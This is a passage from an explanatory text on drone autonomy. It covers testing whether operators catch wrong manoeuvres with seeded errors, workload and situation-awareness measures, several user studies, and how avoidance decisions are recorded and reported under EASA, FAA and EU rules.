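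Direction words can also cause errors. In Nelson and colleagues' design, the drone faces the operator, and "right" means the operator's right, so the drone moves to its own left. That works for someone standing nearby, but when the drone is at the crane, the operator is kilometres away, and "over river" is clearer than "left" or "right".

Nelson and colleagues report that in an initial laboratory test, the system reliably interpreted spoken and on-screen commands and carried them out safely. They did not set out to measure whether operators understand or accept a refusal.

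It is hard to decide whether an operator may overrule the drone's obstacle detection. The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of software that repeatedly overrides people because of one faulty sensor. If the drone's software misidentifies glare as a boom and blocks forward flight, the operator is right to overrule it. But an operator who is sure that the sky is clear may be unable to see a cable.

The answer should depend on why the drone refused. The ceiling doesn't depend on a sensor reading, so the drone can refuse the climb and offer alternatives: "Climb refused: needs 125 m, ceiling 120 m. Can go right, hold or return." If the drone refused because of one doubtful detection, it should show the operator the picture and allow a limited override. It could creep forward at 2 m/s, where it can stop in only 1.1 m, while its other sensors check for the boom. If they detect it too, the drone stops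 again and displays "Boom confirmed by lidar, 12 m ahead."

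## Testing whether operators catch a wrong manoeuvre

Operators are sometimes wrong to overrule a drone, and a good explanation should make them right more often. To test this, designers have to show operators some wrong manoeuvres and count how many they stop. Removing the stated cause in simulation is a separate check, which tests whether the message gives the real reason for a manoeuvre. A message can pass that check and still leave operators no better at noticing a mistake.

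### Setting up the test

The designer starts with the decisions operators will face in service, such as whether to accept a detour or how to respond to a stop in clear air, and builds several simulator scenarios for each. In most scenarios the drone should manoeuvre and report correctly, though some of its correct manoeuvres should look odd, like the right-hand detour at the crane. The rest contain seeded errors, which are wrong manoeuvres or false reports added on purpose.

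Operators must be able to catch a seeded error. If nothing on the screen or in the briefing contradicts the drone, the test measures luck. The crane flight could have these four versions:

| Seeded error | What the message says | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes glare for a boom | "Crane ahead, not on map" | The camera picture shows no crane |
| A boat race has put people under the right-hand route | "Left crosses people (map)" | The briefing mentioned the race |
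| The map lacks a power line across the river | "Going right, over river" | The camera picture shows pylons |
| The battery forecast ignores a strong headwind | No battery warning | The wind reading on the status display |

The drone's own software should generate these messages, because a tester who writes them by hand may reveal too much. If the software mistakes glare for a boom, its message will report a boom.

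Operators also need to do the same task on a display without explanations. This display should keep the alert, map, camera picture and countdown, and leave out only the reason. If the tester also removes the picture, any difference in performance could come from either change. A third display with a simpler cue, such as a confidence score, is also worth including. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a user study in which individual explanations improved people's performance no more than the AI's confidence score did.

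Operators differ a lot in skill, so each should use both displays, with half starting on one and half on the other. They shouldn't recognise a scenario when it appears again on the second display. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a simulator study of drone traffic, Zou (2025) solved this by mirroring the traffic and the wind about the runway's centre line.

### What to measure

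The test mainly measures which manoeuvres the operator overrides and how long each response takes. At the crane, doing nothing counts as consent, so an operator who misses an error may have read the reason and agreed with it, or may have been looking at another drone. A better message could help in the first case, and a better alert in the second. To tell the two apart, the tester can record when the operator looks at the message and ask afterwards whether the detour was right.

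The tester should report response times for good and wrong manoeuvres separately. If an explanation makes operators accept both kinds faster, they may have stopped checking. The tester should also count how often the countdown ran out, because an average of the recorded responses leaves out the slowest operators.

#### Freezing the scene

Overrides don't show how well an operator understood the situation. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, measures this directly. Mica Endsley, whose three-level definition of situation awareness appears throughout this field, developed it in the 1980s for testing cockpit designs. The tester stops the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with the simulator's data. At the crane, the questions could be:

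- **Perceiving:** Which drones are hovering now?
- **Understanding:** Why isn't the drone at the crane going left?
- **Projecting:** What will it do if you don't respond?

The questions should come at random times so that operators can't predict them. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, the video froze after a drone gave an explanation, so viewers could learn when to expect questions. The questions should also cover many topics, because an operator who has just answered one about cables will look for cables for the rest of the session.

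SAGAT partly tests memory, so an operator who has forgotten the battery level but knows where to find it gets no credit. A freeze also interrupts any countdown in progress, so the tester should exclude the affected manoeuvres from the response times.

#### Measuring workload

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a high number means a poor result. They then compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight:

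workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Suppose an operator gives these answers after a session with ten drones:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 960, which gives a workload of 64. This score is mainly useful for comparing two displays. A lower workload isn't always better, since accepting every detour without reading the message also takes little effort.

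### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are not enough

Many studies evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them. In Winikoff's questionnaire, for example, participants say whether an explanation is satisfying and detailed enough, and whether they trust the system. An operator could answer yes to all of these after accepting a detour around a crane that doesn't exist, so the answers don't show whether operators catch a wrong manoeuvre.

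*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers in which people evaluated explanations. It sorts the papers' measures into trust, understanding, usability and how well the human and the AI perform together. These measures often give conflicting results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that participants in user studies preferred more explanations to too few, but those given a lot of information did their task no better than those given little. A designer who relied on preferences would keep adding text to the crane message.

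Trust ratings are more useful if operators give one after every manoeuvre, because the tester can then compare trust in the good manoeuvres with trust in the wrong ones. An explanation that raises both equally makes the drone more convincing but doesn't help operators tell which manoeuvres are wrong.

### Forty manoeuvres, ten of them wrong

In an invented test, an operator judges 40 manoeuvres with each display. Ten are wrong.

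| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong manoeuvres caught | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong manoeuvres missed | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Good manoeuvres needlessly overridden | 6 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Good manoeuvres accepted | 24 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Right decisions | 30 of 40 (75%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

With the explanations, the operator misses six wrong manoeuvres instead of four. Accuracy still rises, because the operator leaves more of the good manoeuvres alone and these are three times as common in the test. Giving only the last row would therefore make the explanations look like a success.

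Both changes have the same likely cause, which is that the operator accepts more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions of this kind, separates the ability to tell good from wrong from the general willingness to object. The measure of ability is:

d′ = z(share of wrong manoeuvres caught) − z(share of good manoeuvres overridden)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Without explanations, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. With them, it is −0.25 + 1.50 = 1.25. The operator is only slightly better at telling wrong manoeuvres from correct ones, while total overrides have fallen from 12 to 6.

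Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. With the penalties used earlier for the crane (1,000 points for flying a wrong detour and 50 for rejecting a good one), the total is 4,300 points without explanations and 6,100 with them, so the explanations look harmful.

In service, however, far fewer than a quarter of manoeuvres should be wrong. If 5 in every 1,000 are wrong and the operator's error rates stay the same, the result changes:

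| Per 1,000 manoeuvres | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong manoeuvres missed | 2 | 3 |
| Good manoeuvres needlessly overridden | 199 | about 66 |
| Right decisions | 79.9% | 93.1% |
| Total penalty | 11,950 | about 6,300 |

Now the explanations look helpful, because they prevent 133 needless overrides for each additional miss. That is worthwhile if the worst outcome is a late parcel. But if a missed error counts for more than about 6,600 points, perhaps because the drone could fall on someone, the display without explanations is better again. A company can do this calculation for its own flights only if the tester reports both error rates, because neither can be worked out from the single figure of 80%.

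The test is also too small. With ten wrong manoeuvres per display, the difference between six and four could easily be chance. To reliably detect a real drop from 60% to 40%, a tester needs roughly 100 judgements of wrong manoeuvres with each display. Ten operators judging ten each would provide that many, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so more operators would be safer.

### COGLE: choosing between two drones

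COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) tested whether explanations could teach people to judge drones for themselves. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes it as a project led by the research company PARC within the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a simulation in which AI-controlled drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. The risks depend on the terrain, the flight decisions and the goals of the mission. For each mission, the user decides which of two imperfect drones is better.

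COGLE gives three kinds of explanation:

- **What:** a text compares what each drone does on the mission.
- **Why:** a text relates this to what each drone is good at. The software works that out through experiments in which it changes the situation and observes what the drone does.
- **Where:** a map highlights risks along each flight plan, including obstacles the user may have overlooked.

In the user study, participants received the explanations after choosing a drone, so that the researchers could test whether they would gradually learn to pick the better one on their own. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

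Stefik and colleagues attribute this to the task being combinatorial, meaning that the outcome depends on the combination of many factors. If a mission had just five factors with three possible values each, there would be 243 combinations, and an explanation of one mission would reveal little about the next. They conclude that explanations should come before the decision, when the user can apply them to the current mission. This conclusion is sensible, but the study didn't test it. Showing the explanations first could also have led participants to accept bad choices, as in the forty-manoeuvre example.

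Another project in the programme had a better result. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a custom version of the video game StarCraft II, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after receiving explanations of it. After the explanations, participants better understood when the AI would do well or badly, and they and the AI performed better together. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations, which makes practice a less likely cause.

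The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one worked better. One plausible reason is that the StarCraft players could reuse what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses, whereas each COGLE mission required a new judgement. If so, operators may learn more easily from explanations of a drone's recurring weaknesses, such as its trouble with low sun, than from explanations of individual detours.

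### Showing how a path planner searches

A different approach is to show people how the path planner works and let them draw their own conclusions. Zou and Borst (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* with 40 staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had no in-depth knowledge of path-planning algorithms.

Each participant studied one of two planners. Theta\* searches a grid, straightening the route as it goes, and always produces the same route in the same situation. Informed RRT\* samples random points, connects them into possible routes and keeps improving the best one. Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the route changed.

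The display revealed more information over five steps. At each step, participants answered the same eight questions, such as whether the planner always finds the shortest path, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| What the display added | Correct, Theta\* | Correct, Informed RRT\* | Confidence, Theta\* | Confidence, Informed RRT\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limits of the search area | 32% | 47% | 58.5 | 57.3 |
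| The grid or the random points | 42% | 53% | 63.2 | 62.4 |
| The places the planner explored | 44% | 57% | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| All the routes it considered | 49% | 61% | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| A replay of the search | 54% | 63% | 75.2 | 72.8 |

Participants understood more when more was displayed, but even when everything was shown, those studying Theta\* answered barely half the questions correctly. Guessing every answer would have given a score of about 31%.

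The extra information generally made participants more confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. They were still more confident when they were right, so they had some idea of what they knew. But the information affected confidence much more than correctness, and a satisfaction survey would have recorded only the rise in confidence.

Some details on the display misled participants. Theta\* searches from points, but the display marked whole grid squares, and several participants changed a correct answer about this to a wrong one. Others thought Theta\* was searching at random because its current position seemed to jump around. Participants did significantly better with the random planner, although Zou and Borst had expected it to be harder to understand. This may be because its random points made its strategy visible.

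Zou and Borst describe most differences between the steps as small. They point out that there were only eight questions, some of them very hard, and that each step added little to the one before. All participants also saw the steps in the same order and answered the same questions five times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A comparison group that spent the same time with the first display would have shown how much practice contributed.

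The questions also tested knowledge of the algorithm. An operator could know that Theta\* doesn't always find the shortest path and still fail to notice that this detour crosses a boat race.

### Supervising simulated drone traffic

In his dissertation, Zou tested a task closer to an operator's job. Sixteen drone experts and drone-traffic researchers from the same university supervised simulated deliveries around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. They had to keep 8 or 16 drones at least 1 km from crewed aircraft without delaying the deliveries too much. After ten training runs, each participant completed eight runs of five minutes. They could press eight buttons to see information such as predicted conflicts, the drone's remaining range and the routes the planner had explored.

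In half of the runs, the planner failed to find a safe route for one drone. In lighter traffic, 15 of the 16 participants solved the problem. In heavier traffic, 11 did so with a grid-based planner and 12 with Informed RRT\*. In the hardest runs, NASA-TLX workload was significantly lower with Informed RRT\*, and several participants said its explored routes gave them an idea of where a solution might be. The drones and aircraft came too close only once in the experiment.

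The most used item was the predicted closest approach between a drone and an aircraft on its current route. Participants opened the range and the explored routes more often when the planner failed. They used the slider to replay the search in only about 6% of runs.

In an earlier survey, *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026), 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts rated information for still pictures of traffic situations. They generally preferred expected outcomes to the planner's inner workings, but considered the inner workings more useful when the planner failed. Zou therefore predicted that participants in the later experiment would open the replay more often after a failure, but they hardly used it while traffic was moving on the screen. People's ratings of information they might want are therefore a poor guide to what they will have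 time to use.

Participants in the simulation often overlooked the failure messages in the corner of the screen because they were watching the map. Some also repeatedly took control of the drone and handed it back, hoping the planner would find a route. Zou suggests that the software should keep looking for a route and alert the operator when it finds one.

This experiment can't show whether the displays helped, because every participant had access to them. It also didn't test whether operators notice a wrong manoeuvre, because the software announced each failure. A drone that mistakes glare for a crane would give no such alert, since it wouldn't have detected an error.

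### Rare failures and long watches

None of these drone studies involved live flights, and none measured how often trained crews catch a wrong manoeuvre. NASA's detect-and-avoid studies used experienced military drone pilots, but gave them no manoeuvre chosen by software to reject. The real consequences of a live flight could also make operators check more carefully or hesitate to intervene.

The largest gap between testing and real use is the time between failures. The planner failed in every second one of Zou's five-minute runs. If ten drones each made a detour every ten minutes and 0.5% of the detours were wrong, the operator would face a wrong one about every 3.3 hours, after some 200 good ones. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, so the catch rate from a short test is probably too high.

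A realistically timed test, with one seeded error per two-hour watch, would take 400 hours to present 100 errors on each of two displays. It is more practical to compare the displays in short sessions with many errors, then run a smaller number of long watches with the better one. If operators catch 60% of errors in the short sessions but only 20% late in a watch, the company needs shorter shifts or fewer drones per operator, however the message is worded.

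Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly, often every six months, to practise engine failures and other emergencies that most of them will never experience in flight. This keeps their responses fresh, but it is weaker practice at noticing a problem, because pilots enter the simulator expecting something to fail.

One remedy is line-oriented flight training. The crew flies a complete simulated trip in real time, with the usual radio calls and paperwork, and the instructor introduces a problem without announcing it or stopping the exercise. Some trips can be uneventful. Drone companies could run their long watches in the same way, so that operators don't know whether a session contains an error.

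Airports test security screeners during real work. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of ordinary bags and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial. A drone company could similarly add a simulated drone to an operator's screen during quiet periods and have it propose a bad detour. The software would have to remove the simulated drone the moment a real one needed attention. The company should also try this in a simulator first, because an operator who suspects that an alert is only a test may respond too slowly to a real one.

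## Recording the decision for investigators and for training

In a simulator, the tester knows which manoeuvres were wrong because the tester planned them. After a real flight, an investigator or engineer has to work this out from whatever the drone and the ground station recorded. A saved flight path would show that the drone turned right at the crane, but not why.

### A record of the crane decision

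| What to keep | Entry for the crane | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Boom detected 10:14:20.0, hover 10:14:23.3, detour 10:14:28.3 | Put events in the air and on the ground in the right order |
| Sensor data | Camera images and laser scans, from 30 s before the detection until the drone is clear | Check whether the boom existed |
| The map as the drone held it | Open air where the boom is; people under the left-hand route, from a map loaded that morning | Separate a bad decision from bad information |
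| Alternatives and their costs | Left 360, right 310. Climb discarded: needs 125 m, ceiling 120 m | Find the factor that decided the route |
| The choice | Collision-avoidance layer braked; path planner chose right | Look for a fault in the right software |
| Software version | Versions of the planner and the obstacle detector, and the planner's weights | Replay the decision |
| The message | The exact words, and the time they appeared: 10:14:23.5 | Know what the operator could have read |
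| The response | None. Another drone selected until 10:14:26.0 | Judge whether silence meant consent |

Clock differences matter because the drone and the ground station usually keep separate logs. Suppose the operator had pressed "reject" at 10:14:27.5, 0.8 s before the deadline. If the ground station's clock ran 2 s fast, its log would show 10:14:29.5, and the operator would appear to have reacted too late. The record should also include when the rejection reached the drone, so that an investigator can tell whether the operator or the radio link caused a delay.

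The company has to save the map itself, not just a link to the current version. If someone removes the people from the map the next day, a replay will send the drone left and make the original choice look like a fault. Some software needs more data for a faithful replay. A planner that samples random points will search differently unless the record includes the number that started its random sequence. For a learned policy with a memory, the record must include the contents of that memory.

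#### Why the message and the data both matter

Investigators can't tell from the message alone whether the stated reason was true, or from the data alone what the operator believed. Suppose the drone takes the right-hand detour over a boat race and the message doesn't mention the boats. If the planner's data included the boats, the company has to correct the message. If it didn't, the message accurately gave the planner's reason, and the map needs correcting.

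The record should include the message as it appeared to the operator, because generating it again from the stored data may produce a different message. The company may have changed the template since the flight, or a display fault may have cut off the last line.

### What EASA wants recorded

EASA uses the term "development & post-ops" explainability for what engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need to know. Section C.3.2 of Concept Paper Issue 02 sets nine objectives for it:

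| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | Identify who besides the users needs explanations, and what they need |
| EXP-03 | Document methods that explain the model as a whole, a single output, or both |
| EXP-04 | Provide a level of confidence in the model's output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits |
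| EXP-08 | Include the results of that monitoring in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user |

EASA's EXP-09 has the most detailed guidance on recording. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. EASA expects three groups to use the data. The company that flies the drone monitors whether its operations are safe. The applicant checks whether the system still behaves as designed, for example whether the camera images still match the conditions assumed at approval. Official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

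For investigators, the record should contain the system's inputs and outputs in chronological order and enough information to identify when cooperation with the user failed. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. If the system is airborne, the aircraft should carry a crashworthy memory that keeps its data without power, and investigators should be able to find and read it.

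The crane record includes rejected alternatives, whereas EASA asks for inputs and outputs but doesn't specifically ask for alternatives. An engineer with the right map and software version could recalculate them, but the cost table is under a kilobyte, so saving it is much easier than relying on a successful replay. EASA's objectives wouldn't cover a hand-written planner, so a company that uses one has to decide for itself to keep the table.

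EASA's 2025 proposal, written in response to the chapter of the AI Act that includes record-keeping, would make part of this a requirement. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. They would also have to control and document changes to a model, which should make it easier to establish which version was flying.

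The June 2026 paper extends the guidance to operations where the user is "either remotely present, or not present". If nobody was watching a manoeuvre, the log may be the only account of it. EASA's announcement of the paper doesn't mention a change to the recording objectives. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA suggested that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and what audit access the authority will need.

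A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), also calls for automatic event logs over a high-risk system's lifetime. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that companies must keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is generally six months. A company could therefore still have a full description of its planner long after deleting the record of what the planner did at the crane. A draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, covers which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to protect them.

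### Flight recorders and drone logs

Large airliners carry two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions. The cockpit voice recorder stores the last two hours of what the pilots said and heard on older aircraft, and the last 25 hours on many newer ones. Both can survive an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. Investigators recovered the recorders of Air France flight 447 from the seabed almost two years after the accident and could still read them.

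On a crewed aircraft, the data recorder shows what the aircraft did, but much of the evidence for why comes from the pilots' conversation. A drone has no such conversation to record, so it has to record how its planner compared routes instead.

Common drone autopilots already log a lot of flight data. PX4, an open-source autopilot, starts recording by default when the motors are armed. It stores sensor readings, estimated position, commands, flight mode, settings and the software version, and can also store distances to obstacles. ArduPilot, also open-source, has an avoidance method called BendyRuler, which tests different headings. The log includes the heading it chose and the clearance on that heading, but not the clearance on each heading it rejected.

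In many designs, the path planner runs on a second computer and sends the autopilot only the next point to fly to. The autopilot's log shows that the drone received a point to its right. The reason for that point is stored on the second computer, if it was set up to log reasons, and the message shown to the operator is stored on the ground station.

A flight recorder also differs from a log written by the operator's own software in who controls it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that investigators can trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The operator's log is more like a crew's logbook, which can be truthful but requires investigators to trust the crew.

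Software can at least make later changes visible. It calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = hash(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the left-hand cost from 360 to 300, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party during the flight. This doesn't prove that the first entry was true, which requires a tamper-resistant component that can prove which software wrote the log.

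*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for drones to keep tamper-evident logs of perception, decisions and movements. It notes that rules for car software already require this kind of traceability, but there is no equivalent for drones. It says one will probably come only after an accident.

A crashworthy recorder may be too heavy for a small delivery drone. The drone could keep the bulky sensor data on board and send the rest of the crane record to the ground during the several seconds it hovers. If it crashed on the detour, the record of its last decision would survive.

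### When a company has to report

No US or EU rule requires a company to report an ordinary avoidance manoeuvre. The duty depends on what happened and what kind of drone was involved:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, flights under Part 107 | Serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or damage to property other than the drone, unless the repair or the property's value is $500 or less | 10 calendar days |
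| NTSB | Death or serious injury, or substantial damage to a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval | Immediately |
| EU, drones that need a certificate or declaration | Events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, including near misses | 72 hours |
| EU, other drones | Death or serious injury, or an event that involves a crewed aircraft | 72 hours |

The FAA's threshold comes from eCFR's *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting*. AOPA's *Reporting unmanned aircraft accidents* explains that the FAA and the NTSB have separate rules, so a company may have to report an event to only one of them. The NTSB also requires immediate notice of certain serious incidents. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 gives a person 72 hours to report to the company, and then gives the company 72 hours to report to the authority. Before it starts flying, a company should agree with its authority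 on which EU row applies.

If the drone hit the crane's boom and the repair cost $2,000, the company would have to report it to the FAA. Part 107 would not require a report if glare made the drone swerve and miss a person by a metre, although that near miss may be the more useful warning.

The required report also leaves out most of what can be learned from this kind of event. According to Professional Photographer's *Reporting requirements for drone accidents and incidents*, an FAA report includes the pilot's details, the drone's registration, the time and place, and a description of the event and any damage. A company that wants the FAA to understand the manoeuvre should attach the decision record.

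### Honest mistakes and routine flight data

People are less likely to report their mistakes to someone who may punish them. The FAA's *sUAS Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026) explains that the agency uses safety event data to improve rules and outreach, but also to investigate potential violations. Drone operators in the US can also report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before sharing what it learns. If the operator files within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for accidents or crimes.

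Under what EU law calls "just culture", staff should not face punishment for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience. This protection doesn't cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts, and national criminal law still applies.

An operator who missed the crane message while dealing with another drone made an honest mistake, unlike one who muted every alert to watch a film. It is harder to judge an operator who lets every countdown run out because everyone on the team does. In that case, the company should look first at the number of drones per operator, and it can check the decision records to see whether the whole team has the same habit.

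The same records make it easy to rank operators by how often they were wrong. An operator who expects punishment for missing an error might start rejecting every detour. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that companies must not use pilots' data to punish them or for commercial gain, and should use it only with their collective consent. Crewed aviation has had to settle similar questions about cockpit voice recordings, and EASA guidance (2016) covers how to protect them in normal operation.

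Airlines also look for problems that nobody has reported. In flight data monitoring, software scans the data from routine flights for events such as a steep approach or a late landing, then counts them by airport, aircraft type and month. Analysts usually work without the pilots' names. EASA requires such a programme for some large aeroplanes and revised its guidance in 2025 to make the programmes more effective.

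A drone company could do the same with stops in clear air, expired countdowns and rejected detours. Suppose operators reject 12 of 400 detours in a month, and nine of the 12 are among the 15 Sunday detours near one school. The map marks the schoolyard as occupied all week, but the operators can see that it is empty on Sundays. None of them would file a report about a single rejection, but the pattern is obvious in the combined data.

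*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that AI incidents and near misses often become visible only after analysts study the logs. Some don't show up even then. For example, if a drone passes 1 m from a wire it didn't detect, its log shows an uneventful flight. The company could run a newer obstacle detector over a sample of old camera images to look for such cases.

### How the records reach operators

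At a debrief, the operator should describe the event before seeing any recording. The instructor can then replay the screen as the operator saw it, with the same message and countdown, before showing the sensor data and the planner's path costs. Seeing a close-up of the boom first would make the right decision look more obvious than it was.

The schoolyard pattern calls for a map that shows people there only during school hours. If operators had rejected good detours because they misread the message, the company would change the wording. It should also tell operators what it changed, since people who never hear back have little reason to keep reporting.

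Old records are good training material for latent explainability, EASA's term for what users learn about a system in advance. An instructor could replay a past encounter, pause before the drone picks a path, and ask operators which way it will go. The instructor could show the crane encounter twice, first with the 8 s crossing and then with a 6 s crossing, where the drone goes left. This would teach operators that the planner doesn't always avoid people.

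Each training case needs a label with the software version. If the company raises the weight on people from 30 to 40 points per second, the route with the 6 s crossing totals 360 points instead of 300 and the drone goes right. An operator who learned from the old case would then expect the wrong manoeuvre.

### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Sensor data fill storage quickly. A laser scanner that measures 300,000 points a second, at 16 bytes each, produces about 17 GB an hour, and compressed video might add 2 GB. Ten drones would therefore produce roughly 190 GB an hour. If each drone makes one avoidance manoeuvre every ten minutes and keeps only the minute of data around it, the total falls to about 19 GB an hour.

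But this method saves only the events the software detected. The drone should therefore always hold the last minute of data in temporary memory, and save it after an impact or a lost radio link, or when the operator presses a "keep this" button. Saving a few random samples from uneventful flight would also give engineers a chance to find obstacles the software missed.

The images may also show people in their gardens. Blurring faces protects their privacy but changes the images the detector used, so a replay might give a different result. A company could blur the copies it uses for training and keep the originals in secure storage for investigators, with a fixed date for deletion.

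Manufacturers may want to keep their cost weights and models secret. DJI, the largest drone maker, encrypts detailed logs on many of its aircraft, so an investigator may need its help to read them. Under EXP-09, EASA expects the applicant to provide the tools and documentation for converting recorded data into a form people can analyse. A company that buys drones should require these in the contract, because the manufacturer may have reasons to be less helpful after an accident.

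### Reasons worked out after the event

If the drone didn't save its reason for a turn, an engineer can replay the flight and find one that fits. But several causes may produce the same turn, and knowing how the flight ended may influence which one the engineer picks. Similarly, an operator who has since learned about the crane may sincerely remember reading a message, even though another drone was on the screen when it appeared.

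The account can change again as it moves from the operator to the company and then to the authority. EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management*, a presentation on handling occurrence reports, warns that this may happen at each reporting stage. The original record should therefore accompany the report. Anyone who later adds a reason for the drone's behavior should label it a reconstruction and list the software version and map used to produce it.
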